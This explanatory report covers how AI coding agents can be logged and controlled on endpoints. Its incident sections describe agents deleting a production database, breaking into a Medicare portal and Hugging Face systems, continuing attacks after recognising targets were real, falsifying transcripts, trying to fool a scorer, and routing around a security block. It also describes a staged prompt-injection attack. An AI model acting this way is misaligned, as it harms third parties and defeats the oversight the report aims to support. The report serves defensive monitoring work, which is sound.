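# Session records and endpoint enforcement for AI agents

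## What does an AI agent do on a computer, and where can it be watched?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, other software carries the action out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Many of the agents now in use write software. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot and Cursor can work on a programmer's computer, where they read and edit files, run commands and contact servers. Security engineers call that computer the endpoint, whether a laptop, a workstation or a server. The model usually runs on the supplier's machines. The supplier also gives business customers a console for accounts, settings and usage records. The model service and the console together make up the AI platform.

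A company that allows agents on its endpoints will want a record of what they did there and a way to block some actions before they take effect. How much it can record or block depends on how the agent's loop works.

### The agent loop

A language model produces text and cannot open a file or start a program itself. The software around it, called the harness, runs the model in a loop, carries out the model's requests and keeps the state of the session. A session is one continuous run of the agent for a user, from the first request to the last action.

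*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps OpenAI's agent follows. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may ask for and a note on the current folder, and sends this prompt to the model. If the model replies with an ordinary message, the turn is over and the user can type again. Otherwise the reply contains a tool call, a structured request for a particular action, such as running a given command in a given folder. The harness runs the command on the endpoint, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, which replies with another tool call or a closing message. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Some tools come with the harness, and others come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents over a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol.

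Anthropic's documentation illustrates the loop with a small job in which the user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in a file. The model first issues a call to run `npm test`, the usual test command for JavaScript projects, and the harness returns three failures. The model then issues calls to read two files, make an edit and rerun the tests, which pass. Its last reply is a sentence reporting the fix. If a rule had refused one of these calls, the model would have received the refusal instead of a result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not go on. The session may well therefore continue after a refusal.

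Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, until the conversation grows too long and a shorter version replaces it. So unless the user has pointed Codex at another server, OpenAI's servers receive each command the model asked for and its output. Bolin notes that OpenAI does not store conversation data for customers who have opted for Zero Data Retention.

### Whose permissions the commands carry

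When the harness runs `npm test`, the operating system starts a new process, and a new process normally runs as the same user as the program that started it. The developer started the harness, which started a shell, which started the test runner, so all three run as the developer. A program and everything it started, directly or indirectly, form a process tree.

Programs reach files, other processes and the network through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each request to the kernel, such as a request to open a file, is a system call. The kernel allows or denies a request largely based on the user account the process runs under. In an ordinary installation, an agent runs under the developer's own account, so a script five levels down the agent's process tree can read any private key the developer can read.

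Anthropic advertises in *How Claude Code works* that the agent can use "any command you could run". Without access to the developer's build tools, an agent would be little help with a failing test. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) examined Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI for the security company Sysdig in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*. They report that such agents typically hold the user's full permissions and are restrained only by their own safety controls. A newly installed coding agent has broad access by default. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) contrasts this with the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975: a program should have only the privileges its job requires, and no access unless it is granted.

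Harnesses and sandboxes can limit what an agent does. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks the user before it edits files, runs tests or executes most other commands. In auto mode, the starting mode in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. Users can also list trusted commands, such as Anthropic's example `npm test`, for the harness to run without asking. These controls determine whether a command runs. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits the files, programs and network addresses a command can reach while running, but it may cover only part of the agent. Codex's sandbox applies to its own shell tool, and Bolin says that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

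### An invented session

The running example is a made-up session. A developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The model replies with a tool call for `npm test`, and the harness runs it at once because the developer has put that command on the trusted list. The command starts a script, which opens a file of cloud account credentials in the developer's home folder and then contacts a server outside the company. The test results come back, the agent finds the bug, and the developer reads that everything now passes.

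This may be legitimate, since some tests have to read a credentials file and open a connection to log in to a cloud service. The script might instead have arrived inside a malicious software package. Even then, the agent only ran the tests, as the developer would have done by hand.

Or the agent may have been misled by a prompt injection, meaning that it read planted text and followed it as an instruction. In that case, the model would have read the text in a project file and altered the script before running it. Hernández and Lo Prete trace this weakness to the design of language models, which receive the user's wishes and the contents of a stranger's file through the same channel of natural language, with no robust separation between instruction and data. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) staged such an attack in *AgentSight*. They told an agent to download and build a small project whose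 README led to a web page with hidden text. The agent read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to a collection server, as though this were a step in the build.

In all three versions of the invented session, the script's last few system calls could be identical.

### Three places to watch from

An observer can watch an agent at the AI platform, in the harness or at the operating system. The AI platform receives the developer's request, the call for `npm test` and the test output, which mentions the credentials file only if the script printed something about it. The harness handles the same call before it runs and can tie it to a user, a machine and a session, but handles it only as a single command, `npm test`. The operating system can record that the test runner started the script, that the script opened the credentials file and that a connection went out, but not what the developer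 asked for.

A sample log entry in Elastic's *13 million tool calls* matches the example. Elastic, a company that makes search and security software, recorded the tool calls of agents on its employees' machines. The sample gives the time, user, host, session and a command that begins with `npm test`, but its file path field is empty. CNCF, the foundation that hosts the open-source monitoring tool Falco, acknowledges the same limit in Prempti, an experimental Falco project that checks tool calls before they run. If an agent writes a program, compiles it and runs it, Prempti logs the commands that compiled and launched the program, but not what the program then did.

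Kernel records have the opposite fault. Hernández and Lo Prete captured a session in which the agent went through its loop five times in ten seconds. The developer got one response, while the kernel handled 64 requests to start a program and several outbound connections. Zheng and colleagues call the difference between the agent-level and system-level views a semantic gap. A monitor in the agent's software may log a successful tool call, and a system-level monitor may log a shell writing to a file, but neither entry shows that a harmless instruction has turned into a harmful act. Their tool collects and combines both kinds of evidence using eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. It merged the 521 events from the staged attack into 37, so an analyst who works from system events alone has a lot to read even for a short session.

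### Seeing and stopping

A record is useful even if it arrives an hour late, but a control has to act before the action happens. Otherwise the two can be very similar, as Elastic's project shows. It uses hooks, which are programs that the harness calls at fixed moments, such as before a tool call, and whose response can stop the call. Cursor waits for the hook's response before it proceeds. Elastic's script always returns "allow" and writes a line to a log, because the company wanted visibility without getting in its developers' way, but it could have returned "deny" instead. Prempti evaluates every tool call against its rules and lets users choose between a mode that only logs the verdict and one that enforces it.

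Such a verdict (allow, ask a person or deny), together with the rule and the reason behind it, is a policy decision. NIST's *Glossary*, from the US standards institute, distinguishes the policy decision point, the component that works out the verdict, from the policy enforcement point, the component that applies it when someone requests access. The two can be on different machines. A company can keep its rules on a central server and have every laptop request verdicts from it. But a "deny" from the server stops an action only if the action must pass through an enforcement point that applies the verdict, and in practice many of the differences between products are in how they enforce verdicts.

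If a company bans agents from reading the credentials file, what the ban blocks depends on where it is enforced. A guide by the University of Vermont explains that Claude Code applies its permission rules inside its own process, before a tool runs. The kernel applies the sandbox's file rules, which cover shell commands and every process they start. A permission rule alone stops the model from opening the file with Claude Code's built-in reading tool, but the script can still read it, because the harness checked only the command `npm test`. A sandbox rule alone blocks the script but not the built-in reading tool, which the sandbox does not cover. The AI platform cannot stop the script at this stage, because its part in the step ended when it sent the tool call.

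### Why existing security software struggles

Most large organisations already watch their endpoints. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that monitors processes and files on a company's machines. In *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems*, Young (2021) told US agencies to adopt EDR, and described it as continuous monitoring combined with automated, rule-based response. The threats Young listed were malware that changes its form, long-running intrusions by skilled attackers, and phishing. EDR logs feed a security information and event management (SIEM) platform. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines a SIEM as a platform that collects, centralises and analyses log data. The SIEM applies rules and filters to pick out anomalous activity and alerts the security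 team. Both EDR and SIEM were built to distinguish an intruder, or a program that behaves like one, from normal work.

An AI agent runs under the developer's account, inside processes the developer launched, and uses the developer's own tools. EDR records process trees, which can help separate the agent's activity from the developer's. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) used them to pick out the alarms that arose below an AI agent on its customers' Windows machines, so Elastic goes somewhat too far in concluding that EDR cannot distinguish the two. Recognising the agent still takes some work. Hernández and Lo Prete found that Gemini CLI, for example, appears in the process list as the ordinary Node interpreter, which plenty of other software also uses.

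Over seven days in June 2026, Sophos found that AI agents doing ordinary work set off rules written for attackers. By number of machines, attempts to access stored credentials made up 56.2 percent of the blocked activity, and suspicious ways of running code made up another 28.8 percent. In one case, Codex tried to download the Python installer from its official site using a built-in Windows utility that attackers favour. When Sophos' software blocked that, Codex switched to another such utility. The Hacker News (2026) cautions that the data cover one vendor's fleet, not the whole industry. The percentages are also shares of blocked activity, so they don't measure how often agents are blocked.

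Another limitation of a SIEM is that the command has already run by the time the event reaches it, as The Hacker News pointed out in a walkthrough of a commercial product for monitoring Claude Code. The article promotes the product, but the point holds for any system that works from logs.

In the invented session, a good EDR product might well flag the script when it opens the credentials file, and might block it. The alert would include the developer's account name, a process tree with an agent near the top, and the address of an outside server. It would not include what the developer asked for, what the agent had read, or whether the agent had changed the script. The analyst would want that information to tell a theft from a cloud login that the test needs.

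## What have incidents shown about the need for session records?

The analyst in the invented session has an alert but no account of what led to it. Investigators were in a similar position several times in 2026, after agents deleted data or broke into other organisations' systems. In the cases with the longest delays, a detailed record of the agent's actions already existed, but nobody looked at it for weeks or months.

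### A deleted database

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where the company tests changes, when it ran a single command that deleted the live data and the backups stored with them in nine seconds. The outage lasted about 30 hours. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists significant data loss. But 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, and the hosting company, Railway, both say the data have since been restored.

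When an agent deletes a company's database, the company needs a session record to work out which command did the damage, whose access the agent was using and what the developer had asked for. The public account comes mainly from Crane, who posted his own timeline.

### Two sets of intrusions that went unnoticed

When an agent reads data and breaks nothing, there is no outage to prompt an investigation. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June UTC), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine for an internal test got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent turned to hacking after the portal refused it certain information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed files,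 and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the discovery using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, during a retrospective search of billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message during a daily inbox check the next afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its own month-long delay to "validating and investigating the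 facts".

OpenAI had kept a record of the run, and Services Australia had logs, which its staff went through after the email to check whether the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. Neither set of records had led anyone to the intrusion in June. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Reviewing records after an incident can also be expensive. According to Information Age's report on the hearing, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to go through about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors.

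Anthropic also found its cases by reviewing old runs. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. A transcript is the record of a session, with the model's tool calls, their results and, in these tests, the model's written reasoning. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and staff had identified all three by 24 July.

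Claude was supposed to be attacking fictional targets. Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. In four of the runs, Claude took credentials from one real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another run, it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems and gave it credentials belonging to a security company. In the remaining run, it broke into a third company's web application. Anthropic notified all three organisations on 27 July and reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything.

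Anthropic conceded that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it explained that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, particularly those run by third parties. It had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally run automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had slightly less than an even chance of including any of the six.

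The transcripts also helped show whether a model knew what it was doing, which network logs could hardly have shown. In the four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and continued anyway. In the web application case, an internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. A network log might show when each attack ended, but not why.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

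In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

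According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), said the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with the benchmark.

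According to Dubach's summary of the timeline, the agents entered production on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says a system that uses a language model to sort security signals flagged the compromise by correlating several of them. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and within hours had a timeline and a list of the credentials touched. Its first attempt had failed because the commercial models it tried refused to process a log full of real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

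Hugging Face still did not know who had attacked it when it disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI named its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been investigating a separate alert from 19 July about unusual account activity in its research systems. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and told Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in its own response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The two companies identified the attacker only by comparing their records.

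OpenAI had received earlier warnings, as Axios also reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to agents using an internal package server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the package server failed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the message board mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

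In hindsight, OpenAI believes that its current monitor, which examines models' reasoning and tool calls, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. Wijk and colleagues did not set out to check the claims in OpenAI's report.

Investigators can misread even a large set of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, with the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. This was too much to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. At first they thought "PHASEONE", which came up throughout the messages, was a stage of a project. On their last visit, OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts, and they learned that PHASEONE was the name of an agent that had been coordinating the work of hundreds of others.

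The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, so that the command shown was not the one that had run. All the falsification they saw was small in scale. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. These statements could both be true if the logs accurately recorded the request while something else ran on the machine, but neither account confirms this. If so, an investigator would need a second record, made outside the agent's session, to find out what ran.

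A smaller disagreement concerns the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. No one could have suggested either motive with much confidence from Hugging Face's logs, because the evidence is in what the agents wrote to themselves and each other.

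### Missing records and unread records

The delays vary widely, and the organisation running the agent was not always the first to notice. The Medicare dates below are Australian.

| Incident | Agent acted (2026) | Organisation running the agent noticed | Affected organisation noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | 24 April | Delay not reported; the service went down | Same company |
| Anthropic's tests, earliest incidents | April | 24 July, after 85 to 114 days | Anthropic sent notice on 27 July; the two it reached had noticed nothing |
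| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, after up to 54 days | 11 September, after 84 days, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI's package server, administrator control | 26 June | 5 July, after 9 days | Same company |
| Hugging Face production systems | 11 July | 20 July, after 9 days | By 13 July, within about 2 days |

The two longest delays happened because nobody read the records. Anthropic already had the transcripts and OpenAI already had the record of the Medicare run, so more logging would not have led to either discovery sooner. In the package server incident, people read the alerts but misjudged them. They lacked a rule for when to stop a test and someone who would apply it.

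Both companies have since changed how and when they monitor sessions. Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI is extending automatic monitoring towards every research workload in which a model has tools, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event surfacing. If staff paged about a severe alert cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

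Records that were missing altogether have been a smaller problem, though they did hamper the Hugging Face investigation. Some of the agents' communication was absent from the data that Wijk and colleagues received. Many agents had used the same credential for the package server, so no one could have told them apart from a log that identified users only by credential. OpenAI is now adding sensors on the machines themselves to catch suspicious behaviour. Hugging Face had a good record of what happened on its own systems but nothing from the agents' sessions. Any organisation attacked by someone else's agent is likely to be in the same position.

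Each of these incidents had at least some record. This is only weak evidence that incidents without records are rare, because investigators are unlikely to find one that has none.

### From test environments to employees' laptops

Apart from PocketOS, all these cases come from AI laboratories' tests, not from employees' laptops. The laboratories had removed many of the usual safeguards, and cybersecurity tests in particular reward models for persisting when blocked. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the harness and standing instructions from its commercial Codex product cut the rate at which agents compromised off-limits systems by more than 99 percent. Anthropic likewise says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. Both companies are assessing their own products, but their assessments are a reason not to treat the laboratory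 cases as a forecast for office use.

The laboratories' record-keeping was probably better than is typical. They stored transcripts in bulk, including the models' reasoning, and could search them months later. An employer whose developers run agents on their laptops may have much less to search, depending on what its tools save and for how long.

The table also contains only incidents that somebody eventually found, so it can't be used to estimate a typical delay. These incidents were discovered through an outage, a security alert or a laboratory's search of its own archives. If an agent copied a credentials file from a laptop without breaking anything, and the employer's security software missed it, the employer would probably never find out. Nobody knows how common such cases are. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents.

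## What should the record of an agent session contain?

A company has to decide what to save before it knows what will go wrong. The simplest way is to start from the questions an investigator would ask, such as who started the session, what the developer asked for, what ran, which files and servers it touched, which rule applied to each action, and who approved it.

### From questions to fields

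| Investigator's question | Fields to record |
|---|---|
| Who started the session, and on which machine? | User, device, session identifier, start and end times |
| Which software was acting? | Agent and version, model and version, identifier of this running copy, settings in force |
| Did another agent start this session? | Parent-session identifier |
| What did the user ask for? | The request, or a pointer to a protected copy |
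| What did the model ask for? | Tool name, tool-call identifier, arguments, and the MCP server if one supplied the tool |
| What ran? | Command, working folder, process and parent process, exit code |
| What did it touch? | File path and operation; network address, port and amount of data sent |
| Which rule applied, and who approved? | A separate policy-decision record |
| Where does each entry come from? | AI platform, harness or operating system |

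Commercial products already collect many of these fields. Cato Networks' *Monitoring Agent Sessions* lists the session identifier, user, hostname, application, model, tools used, policy violations and the mechanism that captured the session. Its timeline has separate entries for prompts, tool calls and permission requests.

The record should include the session's settings because the same tool call can be safe under some settings and risky under others. An investigator needs to know whether the sandbox was on and which commands the developer had put on the trusted list. Developers change these settings, so the harness should save a copy of them when the session starts and log any later change.

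An agent can also start other agents to do part of a job, each with its own session. These sessions don't contain the original human request, so each record should include the parent session's identifier to let an investigator trace the work back to that request. The record should also identify the running copy of the agent, because several agents may share one credential, as they did in OpenAI's tests.

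The exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes, and zero normally means success. It lets an investigator tell a command that worked from one that failed, although a failed command may still have done part of its job. Times should be in UTC. The Medicare intrusion happened on 18 or 19 June depending on the time zone, and investigators comparing two companies' logs can easily lose hours over such a difference.

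The last row of the table, which is easy to leave out, covers a distinction that *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) draws between what an agent's software reported and what the operating system observed. A tool call for a shell command does not prove that the command ran, and a harness may report a file's contents without any evidence that the operating system read that file. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation are a good reason to keep the two kinds of entry apart. Linking them is a separate problem. *ExecWeave* argues that a false link can do more harm than an entry marked "unknown", because it may attribute one agent's action to another.

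### The policy decision as a record of its own

Each policy decision needs its own record, linked to the tool call or system event it concerns, because a refused tool call has a decision but no execution, and one command can involve several decisions. For example, the harness may ask the developer for permission, a company hook may check the same call, and the sandbox may later stop the command from opening a file. A log with a single "allowed" column can record only one of these decisions.

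The record should contain the rule and its version, the verdict, the reason, the mode, the approver and the agent's next action. Security teams usually tighten a rule after an incident, so without the version, an investigator who looked up the rule later would read text that was not in force when the incident happened.

The record should state the control's mode, meaning whether it was enforcing its verdicts or only observing. In observe-only mode, "deny" means that the rule would have stopped the action, but the action went ahead. An "allow" is not always evidence that anyone judged the command safe, for example when it comes from Elastic's log-only hook. If no rule examined a call, or the policy server didn't answer in time, "not evaluated" would be a more accurate entry.

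The approver is not always a person. According to Runlayer's *Sessions*, the documentation for a commercial monitoring product, the product captures an agent's permission prompts and records the tool, its input, the decision and the source of the decision, which may be the user, an automatic approval by the agent or a setting in the client. In Claude Code, `npm test` might run because the developer just approved it, because it is on the trusted list or because the classifier rated it safe. A person looked at that particular call only in the first case. For a standing rule, the record should name who added it and when. Runlayer shows the prompts beside the results of its own scanners, so a reviewer can see whether a developer approved a command that a scanner then flagged.

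The record should link each refusal to the agent's next action. This takes little effort because the harness already logs the next tool call. Without the link, the agent can appear to have stopped after the refusal. An analyst counting refusals would have scored Sophos' block on Codex's download as a success, although Codex then tried another way.

*AI Security Events* (2025) also treats these decisions separately, proposing policy enforcement as one of five categories of security event for AI agents. The other four cover discovery, risk assessment, data access and the tracking of data as an AI system transforms it. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body.

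### Why allowed actions need records too

Even when storage is short, the record should include the actions that went ahead as well as those a control stopped, because the damage in an incident comes from actions that no control stopped. In the invented session, every action went ahead, so a log of only the stopped actions would be empty.

An allowed action may also look harmful only when viewed alongside other actions in the session. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) describes a user asking an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet, searches the customer database, reads a table of employees' pay, and then shares a detailed breakdown in a widely read Slack channel. The user's account may have permission for each step, in which case a log of refusals would contain none of them.

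Their proposed test for this kind of drift compares a job's later actions with its earlier ones. The monitor tracks which combinations of tool type, action, resource type and sensitivity have appeared so far in the job. It flags the job if a risky new combination appears, such as the first external share, and nobody has approved a wider scope. The early, harmless events supply the baseline, so the test requires records of allowed actions. A flag shows only that the agent's reach has grown, which could be due to a prompt injection, a vague request or a sensible change of plan.

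Records of allowed actions also provide the denominator for any statistic about a control. Sophos' percentages lacked that denominator. A security team considering a stricter rule will want to know how often the rule would block its own developers' agents.

A log with no entries may mean that the agent was idle or that the monitor was off. Mishra and Sharad recommend recording "unknown" wherever the monitor could not establish whose authority an action came under, and keeping a list of the tools that should be reporting, so that analysts notice when one stops. The record should also include when monitoring started and stopped, for the same reason. If an administrator switches off collection for a client, Runlayer does not export the missed events later.

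### The invented session, written out

The session record for the test-fixing example would begin with the facts that don't change during the session: the developer's account, the laptop, the agent and model versions, and a session identifier. The parent-session field is empty because a person started the session. The settings show that `npm test` is on the trusted list, the sandbox is off, and the company's credentials rule is in observe-only mode. All the values below are invented.

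| Time (UTC) | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Harness | Request r1: fix the failing billing test (full text stored separately) |
| 10:02:18 | Harness | Tool call c1: shell, `npm test`, in the billing folder |
| 10:02:18 | Harness | Decision d1 on c1: allow; trusted-command rule, version 7; exact match; enforcing; approver: standing rule the developer added on 3 September |
| 10:02:19 | Operating system | Process 4120: `npm test`, linked to c1 |
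| 10:02:20 | Operating system | Process 4127: `node scripts/setup.js`, started by 4120 |
| 10:02:20 | Operating system | File event f1: process 4127 reads the cloud credentials file |
| 10:02:20 | Operating system | Decision d2 on f1: deny; credentials rule, version 2; process started by an agent; observe-only; no approver; next tool call c2 |
| 10:02:21 | Operating system | Network event n1: process 4127 sends 2,310 bytes to 203.0.113.25, port 443 |
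| 10:02:29 | Harness | Result of c1: exit code 1, one test failed |
| 10:02:35 | Harness | Tool call c2: read `src/invoice.js`; decision d3: allow, by default rule |
| 10:02:48 | Harness | Tool call c3: edit `src/invoice.js`; decision d4: allow, the developer approved |
| 10:03:02 | Harness | Tool call c4: `npm test`; decision d5: as d1 |
| 10:03:04 | Operating system | File event f2 and network event n2: same file and address as before; decision d6 on f2: as d2, with no further tool call |
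| 10:03:12 | Harness | Result of c4: exit code 0; closing message to the developer |

The EDR alert did not show whether the agent had changed the script. The session records show that it had not done so in this session, because its only edit was to a different file and came after the script had first read the credentials. `scripts/setup.js` could still have been changed in an earlier session, which the analyst can check by searching all sessions for that path. Decision d2 had no effect on the agent, which received no refusal and continued with an ordinary file read.

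The records don't show whether the script was logging in to a cloud service or stealing a key. To tell which, the analyst has to find out who owns the address and how the script entered the project, which the version history may show.

### What OpenTelemetry and OCSF supply

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the data that software emits about its own operation, already has names for some of these fields. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation with named attributes, and related spans form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for running a tool, with attributes for the tool's name and type, the call identifier and the type of any error. The span can also include the arguments and the result, but only if the user opts in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds attributes for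 the agent's identifier, name and version, the model and a conversation identifier.

This covers the harness's side of the invented session fairly well. However, it has no attribute for a rule, a verdict or an approver, and the tool span has an error type where an investigator would want an exit code. It also has no attribute for the parent session. A trace can show that one agent called another, but only if both report into the same trace.

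The names are also still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a vendor in this field, every OpenTelemetry release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed the generative-AI conventions. Version 1.37 renamed the attribute for the model's supplier, which would break saved searches that use the old name, and version 1.39 added conventions for MCP. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, lists the tool-call attributes as still in development and warns of further renaming. According to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the attributes have since moved to their own repository. TruLens' *Semantic Conventions* adds its own fields for the coding client, editor version and workspace, on the grounds that OpenTelemetry has no convention for coding agents.

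Security teams are more likely to know the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a shared vocabulary for security events. A guest article in VentureBeat gives the example of an employee who logs in from San Francisco at 10:00 and opens a cloud resource from New York two minutes later. A SIEM can connect the two events only if the products that recorded them describe users and locations in the same way.

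AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, by the AWS director who led OCSF's founding, reports that OCSF version 1.8.0 (March 2026) added fields for AI operations that describe the model and the context of a message. The message context includes a session or conversation identifier, the AI's role, the client application, the service and token counts, according to lmodel's *Class*, a third-party rendering of the schema. According to lmodel, software can attach these fields to events about API calls, databases and processes. Process events are the useful ones here because a record of `node scripts/setup.js` starting could then carry the agent's session identifier, although another program would still have to work out which identifier belongs there.

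OCSF's message context has no field for an approver, a verdict or the authority behind an action. Companies could build a policy-decision record from OCSF's general objects for rules and policies, but they might each build it differently. AOS, a project of the software-security foundation OWASP, extends OCSF's event for API calls to log agents' tool use. Its sample record lists the agent as the acting user, with the type "AI Agent". A company that copies this layout needs another field for the person who gave the agent its task.

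According to AWS, the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have begun working to bring the two together. Until they do, a company can use OpenTelemetry's names for entries from the harness and OCSF's names for entries from the operating system, and write its own definition of the policy-decision record.

### Delegated authority

When the developer asks the agent to fix a test, the agent receives authority to act for that purpose. Mishra and Sharad of Splunk, a Cisco company, call this a delegation, which they define as a lasting authorisation that a user or service gives an agent. One delegation may cover many actions, and Mishra and Sharad argue that ordinary logs cannot show which actions belonged to which delegation, even if the logs record every action correctly.

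Suppose one user's agent reads a document, searches Slack, reads a second document, posts a draft in Slack and writes a report, all within a short time. Each event has a different trace identifier. An analyst would count one job if they grouped the events by time, two if they grouped them by tool and five if they grouped them by trace, and the log is consistent with all three groupings.

The proof generalises this. Let *R* be the true assignment of each logged event to a delegation. The log contains the events, their causal links and their attributes, but not *R*. Suppose there are at least two events and two delegations, *d₁* and *d₂*. Assign a set *S* of some, but not all, of the events to *d₁* and the rest to *d₂*. A different set *S′*, chosen the same way, gives a different assignment but the same log, because the log does not depend on the assignment. So nobody can recover *R* from the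 log.

The proof is valid, but it nearly restates its main assumption, that no logged attribute reveals the delegation. Its practical relevance depends on whether that assumption holds. It does not hold on a laptop where each session serves a single request, because the session identifier already reveals the delegation. The paper's shorter illustration, with six events, fails because all the Google Drive events are in one trace and all the others are in another, so its two supposedly different groupings are the same.

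Mishra and Sharad anticipate this reply and give three reasons why a session identifier is not enough. Agents that work together in different software produce separate sessions, retries can spread one job over several sessions, and a plain identifier cannot show that one agent passed part of its authority to another. A parent-session identifier solves much of this if every agent reports it. It doesn't separate two unrelated requests that a developer makes in one long session. To separate them, each tool call would also need the identifier of the request it serves.

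They set four requirements for a log from which an investigator can reconstruct a delegation:

- Every event carries a lasting delegation identifier.
- The log represents authority separately from cause and effect, since one delegation can cover unconnected actions, and one chain of actions can involve several delegations.
- When an agent passes on authority, the new delegation is linked to its parent, so that a search can return the whole family.
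- All tools use the same basic vocabulary for actions and resources, beginning with read, write, share and invoke.

To meet them, the authors propose a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway creates the delegation identifier, ties it to a logged-in user, and treats any label from the agent as an unverified hint. Only seven fields are required: the time and identifiers for the event, delegation, user, agent, tool and action. The gateway suits services such as Google Docs and Slack, where each operation passes through it. On a developer's laptop, it would log `npm test` as one "invoke" and miss any access to the credentials file, so the operating system's records would need the delegation identifier too.

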